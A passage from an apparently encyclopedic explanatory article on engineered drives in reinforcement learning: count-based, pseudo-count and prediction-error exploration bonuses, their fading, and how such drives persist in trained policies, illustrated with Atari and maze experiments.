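# Empowerment and curiosity bonuses as engineered drives in reinforcement learning

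## What is an engineered drive, and why give one to a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer's code computes after each action. In the simplest case it measures only success at the task, such as points in a game or the distance a robot has walked. Some designers add a second number that measures something else, such as how unfamiliar a place is, how badly the agent predicted what it then saw, or how much control it has over what happens next. An engineered drive is an added reward of this kind. It gives the agent something to learn from while the task gives no reward. Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, date one of the first such systems to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described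 a form of artificial curiosity.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process, which *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes as a loop. The agent observes a state, such as the picture on a game screen, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The loop repeats until the episode ends, for example when the player runs out of lives. The policy is the rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

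Training aims at the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes this total, the discounted return, as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.99 a reward that arrives 100 steps later than another counts for about 37 per cent as much, so the agent can still learn to work towards it.

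Reward affects the policy through training. If a sequence of actions ends in reward, the training algorithm changes the weights so that the policy chooses those actions more often. The policy doesn't need to receive the reward as an input, which is important when someone wants to remove a drive.

### When the task pays nothing

An agent has to find a reward before it can learn from it. The usual method is to choose some actions at random. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classes this as undirected exploration, because it uses no knowledge of which parts of the environment the agent has already seen. It works well enough where almost every action earns some reward.

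The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is the standard case where random exploration fails. The first reward is a key in the first room. To get it, the player must go down a ladder, down a rope and down a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) multiply the chances of completing these five stages to get the chance of reaching the key. If each stage had a one in ten chance of success, the player would complete all five one time in 100,000. They report that uniformly random play actually earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

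The blind cliff walk is a toy problem that isolates the difficulty of finding a rare reward. The agent starts at one end of a row of N states and has two actions, one that moves it forward and one that drops it off the cliff and back to the start. Only the last state gives a reward. An agent acting at random needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach it, or about a million for N = 20. Even a few successes may not be enough for it to learn from. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, the deep-learning agent that made Atari games a common test bed, scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge* after 200 million frames of training with random exploration.

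A drive is only one possible remedy. The designer could instead make the task reward denser by rewarding each stage along the way, but Aubret and colleagues note that this takes expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors. For a navigation task it can even be circular, because code that rewards each step that shortens the path to the goal must already be able to compute the shortest path. Salimans and Chen instead started the agent just in front of the key, at a point copied from a recorded human game, and moved the starting point back as the agent mastered each stretch. On the cliff walk, this cuts the learning time from exponential to quadratic in N. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it brought a score of 74,500, compared with 6,600 for the better of two count-based agents in their comparison. The score fell to about 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time,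 and the method requires both a demonstration and a simulator that can restart from any moment. An exploration bonus requires neither, which explains much of its appeal.

### The added term

The common recipe adds the bonus to the task reward at every step:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, b$$

Here b is the bonus, or intrinsic reward, and β is a weight that the designer sets. When β is zero, the agent learns from the task reward alone. Some experiments instead drop the task reward, so the agent learns only from the bonus. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the task reward is zero at every step until the agent reaches the key, so before then it learns only from βb. Reaching the foot of the first ladder for the first time now earns a bonus, which helps split the long sequence of actions leading to the key into shorter ones that each end in a reward.

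Three families of bonus recur in the literature:

- A count-based bonus shrinks as the number of visits to a state grows.
- A prediction-error bonus equals how badly a learned model predicted what the agent then observed.
- An empowerment bonus pays the agent for being in states where its actions have a large and reliable influence on what it will observe later.

The word "intrinsic" is slightly misleading, since a human designer writes the formula for b just as she writes the formula for the task reward. The two rewards differ in their inputs. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if the code computes it only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. Aubret and colleagues add that a task reward is a fixed function of the environment, regardless of the agent's past experience.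 The key in the first room is worth the same on the thousandth visit, whereas a count-based bonus for entering that room shrinks with repeated visits.

Many bonuses therefore shrink as the agent grows familiar with its surroundings. Yuan treats this as a practical defect of both novelty and prediction-error bonuses, because the incentive to explore vanishes with the rewards. Empowerment, as Belikov points out, depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, but not on the policy. Repeated visits do not reduce it, so an agent that has found a state with many options can collect the bonus for as long as it stays there.

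### How far the word "drive" fits

Psychologists took the word "drive" from engineering. Robert Woodworth, who moved the field from talking about instincts to talking about drives, had in mind the supply of energy that sets a machine in motion (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019, *A History of Human Motivation Theories*). Clark Hull proposed the best-known version of the idea in 1943. He named four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. In his theory, deprivation raises a drive, behaviour that lowers the drive grows stronger, and the need later returns.

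Computational work has since put Hull's scheme into a formula. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* defines the drive D as a quantity that grows with the distance between the body's internal state H and a setpoint, and the reward as the amount by which an outcome lowers it:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose D is the distance between an animal's energy level and a setpoint of 10. An animal at level 6 that eats a meal worth 3 units reduces D from 4 to 1 and earns a reward of 3. An animal already at 10 that eats the same meal raises D from 0 to 3 and earns −3. By evening both have burned enough energy that the meal would earn a positive reward.

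Exploration fitted this scheme badly from the start. In 1930 Henry Nissen observed rats crossing an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze. Robert Butler's monkeys learned to solve discrimination problems when the only reward was a look at their surroundings, and Harry Harlow's did so for the chance to handle new objects. Some researchers responded by naming new drives for exploring, looking and manipulating. Ryan and colleagues consider this a poor solution, since the new drives corresponded to no bodily deficit and reduced nothing that anyone could measure. According to Kaplan and Oudeyer, Robert White made a similar objection in 1959, arguing that the tendency to explore is never satiated and does not restore any balance in the body. White instead proposed a motive of competence, a satisfaction in producing effects on the world. Daniel Berlyne, who worked on curiosity in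 the same period, held that animals find situations of intermediate novelty most rewarding.

The types of drive that engineers build follow these ideas fairly closely. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) sorts intrinsic motivations into those based on novelty, prediction and competence. Count-based bonuses fall under novelty, and prediction-error bonuses under prediction. Empowerment is close to competence, though it measures how much control is available to the agent, not how much skill the agent has gained. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) in turn uses formulas built for artificial agents to make the psychological theory more exact.

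White's claim that curiosity never satiates is too strong, at least for some of what animals do. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia article on the animal research, describes monkeys that spent two, four or eight hours in an empty lit box before a small door to the outside was unlocked. The longer they had been confined, the more often they pushed the door open. Monkeys kept in the dark pressed a lever for a flash of light more often after longer deprivation, and less often as the session went on. Both the increase with deprivation and the decline during the session resemble hunger. Rats with a new object in the cage behave differently. They lose interest within minutes, and a second new object revives it at once.

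A typical novelty bonus reproduces the pattern seen in the rats but not the one seen in the monkeys. It drives behaviour without any task, weakens with familiarity, and recovers when the agent meets something new. But a lifetime visit count does not fall while the agent is idle, so deprivation does not strengthen the drive. There is also usually no setpoint beyond which more novelty would reduce the agent's reward. Human curiosity about a particular question aims at one missing piece of information and stops when the person finds it, as Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) observe in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*. Most artificial versions lack this feature.

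These gaps result from design choices. A programmer could give an agent a need that returns after being met, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* builds on rewards of that kind. For the usual bonuses, though, the word "drive" can mislead because it suggests a pressure inside the agent that grows when frustrated and eases when satisfied. Whether a trained agent has anything like that depends on where the drive is located.

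### Three places where a drive can sit

"Switching off" a drive means removing the agent's push towards novelty or control while the agent keeps working. A household robot trained in simulation with a novelty bonus might learn to open every cupboard it passes.

The drive is at first part of the reward function used in training, where it consists of a few lines of code and a value of β. Setting β to zero switches it off, but this affects only later weight updates, so it has no effect if training has already finished.

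Training can also leave a drive in the weights of the policy. The robot in the kitchen may have no reward code and still open cupboards, because earlier updates made that action likely. B. F. Skinner's account of animals fits this case better than Hull's. Ryan and colleagues explain that, in Skinner's view, animals emit behaviour that reinforcement strengthened in the past, rather than acting in order to get reinforcement. Skinner also described extinction, the decline of a behaviour once its reinforcement stops, but extinction requires learning, so it can't occur in a policy with frozen weights. To switch off the drive in such a policy, the designer must change the weights, by further training or by restoring an earlier copy, or replace the policy.

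Further training without the bonus may not be enough to end the agent's habit of opening cupboards, because it stops rewarding the habit but does not penalise it. Training discourages the habit only to the extent that it reduces task reward, for instance by delaying a reward, which is then discounted more. If the habit doesn't reduce task reward, it may last until the designer trains against it directly.

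Finally, a drive can be part of a learning process that continues after deployment. Kaplan and Oudeyer describe experiments, each lasting about half a day, with a four-legged robot on a play mat surrounded by toys. One module predicts the consequences of the robot's actions. A second estimates how fast those predictions are improving in each kind of situation, and the robot favours the situations with the fastest expected improvement. In a typical run, it began with random movement, went through phases of biting, looking around and vocalising in all directions, and only later bit the toy that could be bitten. Both modules kept learning throughout, so as each activity became predictable, the robot moved on to another.

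To switch off this third kind of drive, the designer has to cut the link between the curiosity signal and the robot's actions. If the designer only froze the two modules, the robot would keep choosing activities by its last estimates. Those estimates could no longer fall as an activity became familiar, so the robot would probably repeat the same one. If the running process also updates a separate policy, the designer has to deal with any habits that policy has already learned, as with the household robot.

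A bonus that has faded differs from one that the designer has removed. When an agent has visited everything within reach, a count-based bonus falls to almost zero, but its code is still in place, and a new building would raise the bonus again if the agent were still learning. Removing the bonus rules this out. In either case, the agent may continue to explore or keep its options open, which is what "persistence" means in the following sections. Explaining persistence requires knowing whether a bonus is still being computed, whether the agent is still learning, and what the weights already contain.

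## How do novelty counts reward exploration, and when does the reward run out?

The simplest novelty bonus needs only a table that counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. After N tries, the bonus is β/√N, where β is a weight the designer sets. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one try, 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000.

Suppose a second action is so familiar that its bonus is negligible, but it earns 0.05 more task reward. Ignoring later rewards, an agent with β = 1 chooses the novel action until it has tried it 400 times, when the bonus has fallen to 1/√400 = 0.05. It then switches to the familiar action. The number of tries before the switch is (β/advantage)², where the advantage is the difference in task reward. Halving β therefore cuts the number to 100, while reducing the advantage to 0.005 with β = 1 raises it to 40,000.

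The bonus never reaches zero, but it effectively runs out when it falls below the available task reward. If no task reward is within reach, even a bonus of 0.0001 is enough to keep the agent heading for whatever it has tried least.

### Optimism about the unknown

The square root comes from statistics. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain the idea with a row of slot machines whose average payouts the player doesn't know. For each machine, the player works out a range that probably contains the true average, then plays the machine whose range has the highest upper end.

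The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so suppose each range extends 1/√n above and below the average after n plays. Machine A has paid 0.5 on average over 100 plays, so its range reaches up to 0.6. Machine B has paid 0.4 on average over 4 plays, so its range reaches up to 0.9, and the player chooses B. If B keeps paying 0.4 on average, its range reaches up to only 0.6 after 25 plays, and the player goes back to A. The plays on B were still useful because they could have revealed a better machine. Rao and Whiteson call this principle "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

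Strehl and Littman carry the idea over to Markov decision processes with an algorithm called MBIE-EB, short for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. The agent uses its experience to estimate the reward R̂ of each action and the probabilities P̂ of the states that may follow. It then computes a value V for every state x. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, give the equation as

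$$V(x) = \max_{a}\left[\hat{R}(x,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[V(x')] + \beta N(x,a)^{-1/2}\right]$$

The value V(x) of a state x is the maximum, over the available actions a, of the sum of the estimated reward, the bonus and the discounted value of the next state x'. Because V(x') also includes bonuses, the agent will plan a path through familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one, which random exploration cannot do. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a bonus of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.90 now.

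Strehl and Littman prove that MBIE-EB learns efficiently even in the worst case. With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent acts clearly worse than the best policy stays below a limit that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. The proof does not limit when those steps occur, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment and has to make its mistakes there once it arrives. An agent that has acted almost perfectly for a million steps may therefore start exploring again when a door opens, which is how the algorithm is meant to work. Rao and Whiteson caution that model-based interval estimation needs careful tuning in practice.

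A bonus that fades faster loses the guarantee. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus bounded by β/N can provide it, whatever the value of β. With β = 1, such a bonus is at most 0.01 after 100 tries, while the uncertainty about the action's average reward is still about 0.1. Early bad luck could therefore lead the agent to abandon a good action permanently.

### Counting screens that never repeat

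A table of counts helps little in a video game, because the exact same screen rarely appears twice. Nearly every count would be zero or one, so nearly all screens would look equally novel.

Bellemare and colleagues replace the table with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens it has already processed. Seeing a screen changes its probability sharply if the screen is new, but barely at all if the agent has often seen it or others like it. The size of the change can therefore be used to estimate a count.

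Let ρ be the probability of a screen before one more observation of it, and ρ' the probability afterwards. Suppose these came from an ordinary table, with N sightings of this screen among n in total. One more sighting would add one to both numbers:

$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Putting this into the second gives ρ'(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

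$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

The formula gives the correct count for a screen that the agent has seen once in 100 observations. In this case, ρ = 1/100 and ρ' = 2/101. The numerator is 1/100 × 99/101, or 99/10,100. The denominator is 2/101 − 1/100, which is also 99/10,100, so N = 1.

The formula also gives a sensible count where a table fails. Suppose the agent has never seen a particular screen but has seen many similar ones, so the model assigns it a probability of 0.010, which rises to only 0.011 after the agent sees it once. The pseudo-count is then about 9.9, and the agent earns roughly the bonus for a tenth visit.

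Bellemare and colleagues tested the estimate on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their scripted agent waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for the next 250,000, and then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew, on average, in proportion to the real count. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, but the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers. The pseudo-count for the top also rose slightly during the second waiting period, because much of the screen looks the same whether the chicken is at the top or the bottom.

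*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* sets the bonus for hard games to 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the screen's pseudo-count. A new screen earns 0.5, a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 earns about 0.05, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earns 0.005. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent learned within 50 million frames to travel consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms of the first level. One run was scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames, when most published agents scored close to zero. The experiment showed that counting could work on raw images, though other agents have since scored far higher.

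### Better ways to count

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaced the crude first density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The new agent reached a higher maximum score than the old one in 52 of 57 Atari games. But on *Montezuma's Revenge* it averaged 2,514 points against 3,706 for the cruder model, so a more accurate model of the screen did not guarantee better exploration.

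PixelCNN also changed how the bonus fades. The network trained best at a constant learning rate, which keeps it adjusting to whatever the agent has seen most recently. When the agent returns to a room after some time elsewhere, the probability of that room's screens rises a little again, and the agent earns a small bonus. Ostrovski and colleagues counteract this by scaling down the measured change in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training steps. But if the change before scaling stays constant, the bonus falls only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of n, so a hundred times more training would cut it by about two thirds.

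In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent routinely walked back to one side of a room where it could earn no task reward, just to "take in the sights", as the researchers put it. They also remark that agents with the bonus seem never to stop exploring, since different runs made progress at very different times. The agent was still collecting a bonus for each return, so none of this behaviour outlasted its reward.

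Density models also have technical restrictions. Their probabilities must add up to one, the probability of a screen must rise whenever the model observes it again, and the model must train on each visit exactly once. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) avoid all three restrictions in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* by counting without a density model.

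Their method starts from a fact about coin flips. If heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, the square of the average of n fair flips has an expected value of 1/n. For one flip, the average is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1. For two flips, the four equally likely outcomes have averages of +1, 0, 0 and −1, and the mean of their squares is 1/2. In general, squaring the sum of n flips gives n terms that each equal 1, plus products of different flips that have an expected value of zero. The expected total is n, and dividing by n² gives 1/n.

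Each time the agent visits a state, the program flips several coins, stores each result with that state as +1 or −1, and trains a neural network to predict the flips from the state. Because the flips are random, the network minimizes its squared error by outputting, for each coin, the average of the flips stored with that state. Squaring these outputs and averaging them over the coins gives an estimate of 1/N, where N is the number of visits to the state. The bonus is the square root of this estimate. Using several coins makes the estimate less noisy.

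A network that has never trained on a state might output a value near zero, which would make the state look extremely familiar. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that an unfamiliar state starts with a count of about one. They also train more often on states that seem rare, because common states would otherwise dominate the training data.

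They compared the methods on a 42-by-42 grid that the agent saw only as images, while the program kept the true counts. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip estimates were close to the truth, but PixelCNN assigned the same bonus to places the agent had visited once and places it had visited 25 times. The extra accuracy made little difference on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where all the exploration methods they tried scored about the same. When they made the game respond more randomly to the agent's actions, the coin-flip bonus did better than random network distillation, a popular prediction-error bonus. This fits the theory, since the 1/√N bonus is meant to reward enough repeat visits to average out chance.

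The coin-flip network trains on a stored sample of past visits. If the store is too small to hold them all, visits drop out of the count, and a place the agent has not visited in a long time could in principle become novel again. Lobel and colleagues report that a larger store slightly improved performance on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Lifetime and episodic novelty

All of these counters measure lifetime novelty, which is novelty relative to everything the agent has experienced in training. Episodic novelty resets each episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two on small dungeon games. In one, the agent must cross a series of rooms with lava walls and earns a reward only at the exit. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N for each map position. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in the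 current episode and 0 for any repeat.

They varied how many different maps the agent might face. Without any bonus, the agent earned close to nothing. With a bonus, the average task rewards over five runs were:

| Number of maps | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lifetime bonus fails across many maps because the exit moves between them. By the time the exit appears in the top left corner, the agent may have used up that corner's bonus on earlier maps, where the corner was empty. The episodic bonus instead fails on a single map with many corridors, where it averaged only 0.10, against 0.96 for the lifetime bonus. When an episode has time for only one corridor, every corridor has the same episodic bonus, so the agent has no reason to switch after a dead end. The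 lifetime bonus shrinks in each corridor the agent has tried, which gives the agent a reason to try another.

The choice of what to count matters as much as how long the program keeps its counts. When Henaff and colleagues counted on-screen messages instead of positions, agents with the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 in the lava rooms, even with unlimited maps. A message that a door has opened is a sign of progress on every map.

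Only the lifetime bonus fades over training. Suppose an agent passes through 50 positions in each episode and β is 0.01. After 10,000 visits to each position, the lifetime bonus adds up to 0.005 per episode, while the episodic bonus still adds up to 0.5, as it did in the first episode. Late training with a lifetime bonus is therefore close to training on task reward alone, which can correct exploratory habits that reduce task reward. Training with an episodic bonus has no such phase unless the designer lowers β.

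Henaff and colleagues found that multiplying the episodic and lifetime bonuses worked well both in the lava rooms with unlimited maps (0.83) and in the corridors (0.91). Adding them worked less well in a larger set of tasks, which they suggest is because the lifetime bonus shrinks and leaves the episodic bonus to dominate the sum. A product shrinks along with the lifetime bonus. They also mention that some programs divide the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which keeps its scale steady but can also push a fading bonus back up.

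### A bonus that grows with neglect

Richard Sutton designed a bonus that depends on time instead of visits. He was working on agents that learn a model of their surroundings and practise in it between real steps, which he called Dyna. In Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the version with the bonus has the name Dyna-Q+. In the notation that Towards Data Science's *Reinforcement Learning* uses, the agent plans as if an action earned

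$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

where r is the modelled reward, τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ is a small constant.

With κ = 0.001, the bonus for an untried action is 0.01 after 100 steps, 0.1 after 10,000 and 1 after a million, counting from the last time the agent tried it. An action that earns 0.05 less than the best alternative becomes worth trying after 2,500 steps, because 0.001 × √2,500 = 0.05. The agent tries it, τ returns to zero, and the bonus builds again. If nothing changes, this cycle repeats about every 2,500 steps for as long as the agent keeps learning. If the action earns 0.1 less, the interval is 10,000 steps.

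This bonus is useful because the world may have changed. The distance a randomly drifting quantity strays from its last known value typically grows with the square root of time, so √τ can stand for uncertainty as 1/√N does in an unchanging world. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski later derived such bonuses more systematically from a statistical model of uncertainty, which they tried out on mazes with moveable barriers.

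Sutton tested his agents in two changing mazes. In the first, he blocked a short path to the goal after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q agents found the new path about 800 steps later, with or without the bonus, because the blocked path no longer led to the goal and they had to try others. In the second maze, he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old path in place. Only Dyna-Q+, the agent with the bonus, found it. The other agents were still reaching the goal by the old path, so nothing led them to try another.

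Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate in the first 3,000 steps because it spent some of its time checking actions that were no better. Sutton notes that in a world that never changes, Dyna-Q+ will eventually do worse than the same agent without the bonus. He suggests that another learning process could adjust the constant to how changeable the world is.

Of the bonuses based on counts or visits, the Dyna-Q+ bonus most resembles hunger, because it builds up during deprivation, falls when the agent acts on it, and then builds up again. It fits the behavior of the monkeys that pushed a door open more often after longer confinement better than a visit count does. An agent with a lifetime count gradually explores less in a closed environment, whereas Dyna-Q+ keeps returning to every neglected action until someone sets κ to zero or stops the learning.

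### Using up a bonus too early

A fading bonus can also run out before it has led the agent anywhere useful. For example, an agent might start at a junction of two corridors, each 100 cells long, with a lifetime bonus for every new cell. It explores the first 50 cells of the left corridor, then drifts into the right one and spends many episodes there. As its policy network adapts to the right corridor, it loses much of what it had learned about the left. When the right corridor is exhausted, the agent is back at the junction. Cell 51 on the left would still earn the full bonus, but the 50 cells before it now earn very little, so the agent has hardly any reward from which to relearn the way there.

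An agent with a complete table is less prone to this problem. Strehl and Littman describe a method that starts every action at the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The untried step from cell 50 to cell 51 keeps a high value in the table, and planning carries that value back to the junction. An agent that uses a neural network has no entry for a screen it has never processed, so it learns of the bonus there only by arriving.

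Bellemare and colleagues warn that their density model learns much faster than DQN, so the bonus for reaching a place can shrink before the agent has learned how to get there. Ordinary Q-learning, the method behind DQN, updates its estimates for earlier steps one step at a time, working back from a reward. Bellemare's and Ostrovski's groups therefore both mixed in a second kind of update, which uses the total reward the agent collected up to the end of the episode, so that a distant bonus immediately affects the estimates for the earliest steps. Ostrovski and colleagues tested the bonus and the faster update separately. On the hardest games with rare rewards, neither helped much alone, but together they brought rapid progress.

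In the *Freeway* test, the pseudo-count for the far side of the road rose while the chicken stood at the start, because the screens look alike. An unexplored room that resembles a familiar one would likewise lose some of its bonus before the agent ever entered it.

An agent can protect its route to unexplored regions by keeping the policies that found it. *PC-MLP* (Song and Sun, 2021) stores every policy the agent has learned, gathers data from a random mix of them, and gives a bonus for situations that the whole collection rarely reaches. Song and Sun say they do this to stop the agent's model of the environment from forgetting old regions. In the two-corridor example, the policy that walks to cell 50 would stay in the collection, so the agent could still gather experience at the edge of the unexplored part. The collection would also keep every exploratory policy after its bonus had faded,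 and the designer would have to choose which one to deploy.

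## What does an agent rewarded for surprise do?

Unlike a count-based bonus, a prediction-error bonus fades only as fast as its model learns. Suppose the bonus is the squared error, as is usual, and a model starts by predicting 0 for a quantity that is always 1. If each visit removes a fifth of the remaining error, the bonus falls from 1 to about 0.01 after ten visits, while a count-based bonus of 1/√N would still be 0.32. If each visit removed only a hundredth of the error, the prediction-error bonus would still be 0.82 after ten visits. The same room can stay rewarding for a few visits or for hundreds, depending on the learner.

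### Two networks with opposite goals

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an early design of this kind. A controller chose the actions, and a world model predicted what the agent would observe next. Training reduced the world model's errors, but the controller earned a reward when those errors were large. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes this as a zero-sum game between the controller and the model.

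In the first implementation, the world model had an extra output that learned to predict the size of the model's error, and the controller learned to choose actions that raised this output. According to Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, the controller should find a sequence of actions whose results the model predicts badly. As the model learns from those results, its error should fall and the sequence should stop earning reward. The controller should then get "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and move on to something the model still cannot predict.

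Rewarding a model's prediction error only works if the error can fall. It never falls where outcomes are random, so in the same paper Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead.

### The curiosity module

Images add a further difficulty, because much of what changes in them may be irrelevant to the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It could never predict the position of every leaf, so a bonus for errors in predicted pixels would keep it watching. Their curiosity module instead predicts a short description of the next screen. It works in four steps:

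1. An encoder network turns the current screen s_t into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s_t).
2. A forward model takes this list and the agent's action a_t, and predicts the list for the next screen.
3. The program encodes the real next screen and pays the agent in proportion to the squared distance between the predicted list and the real one.
4. An inverse model takes the lists for both screens and infers which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder.

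The bonus in the third step is

$$b_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where φ̂ is the prediction and η is a scaling factor. Suppose the lists had only two numbers. If the forward model predicts (0.5, 0.2) and the real screen gives (0.9, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. With η = 1, the bonus is 0.125. Once the model has learned to predict (0.8, 0.5), the bonus is only 0.005.

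The fourth step matters because an encoder trained only to make the next list predictable could produce the same list for every screen, making the error zero everywhere. Inferring the action requires the encoder to keep information about what the action changed, such as the agent's position, but it can discard information about the leaves.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, where the only task reward was for finding a vest. They ran each agent only three times. Starting 270 steps from the vest, the agent without the bonus never learned the task, while the agent with the module always reached a perfect score, even when white noise covered 40 per cent of the image. Starting 350 steps away, the agent with the module succeeded in two of its three runs, while an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels never succeeded.

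The module may also discard too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted the encoding to include things that the agent cannot control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but the agent's own action can often be inferred without that information. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) warns that features learned this way may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

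In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on the bonus alone crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level. One obstacle was a pit 38 per cent of the way through, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. An agent that falls in dies without seeing the far side, so it never receives the bonus that would reinforce the jump.

Pathak and colleagues then ran the trained policy on the third level without any further learning. It covered an average distance of 319, on their scale, while an agent trained from scratch on that level for 1.5 million iterations covered 12. The exploratory skills were in the weights and worked without further reward. When the first agent instead continued training on the third level, still with the bonus as its only reward, its average fell to 98. It could not get past one hard point and had already learned to predict everything before it, so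 it received almost no bonus, and its policy slowly degenerated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. A simpler explanation is that updates with almost no reward to guide them damaged the skills. The experiment had no task reward that could have preserved the useful ones.

### Imitating a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the need to predict what an action will do. Their program creates a neural network with random weights and never trains it. This target network, f, turns each screen into a list of numbers that mean nothing but are always the same for the same screen. A second network, the predictor f̂, trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to output the same numbers. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs:

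$$b(s) = \lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

The predictor matches the target well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on others, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen. The bonus therefore behaves more like a visit count than like surprise in the ordinary sense. An agent can fully expect to enter a room and still earn a large bonus there, because it has rarely seen the room.

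Burda and colleagues list four causes of large prediction error. The model may have seen too little similar data, the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. Only the first is a good reason to reward the agent. Distillation removes the second cause because the target always gives the same output for the same screen. It also removes the third if the designer builds a predictor capable of matching the target.

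The method would fail, however, if the predictor learned to copy the target exactly, because its error would then be zero even in rooms the agent had never entered. To test whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, mixing many zeros with varying numbers of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose. Ordinary training therefore did not generalise well enough to make the error on unfamiliar images as low as on familiar ones.

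On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the distillation agent averaged 8,152 points at the end of training, compared with 4,753 for the average human. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. With the distillation bonus and no task reward, agents found more than half of the 24 rooms. In one longer run with the task reward, an agent visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level, scoring 17,500.

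The bonus helped much less with plans that require giving something up. To finish the first level, the player has to save two of the four keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that are easier to find. Burda and colleagues found that the agent's bonus for saving keys was too small to offset the task reward it lost by not using them sooner, so it rarely completed the level. On *Pitfall!*, another game with very rare rewards, agents with the bonus found no positive reward.

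### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

The *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested how agents behave when their only reward is a prediction-error bonus. It covered 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, two-player *Pong* and two three-dimensional mazes. In the main experiments, the researchers used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

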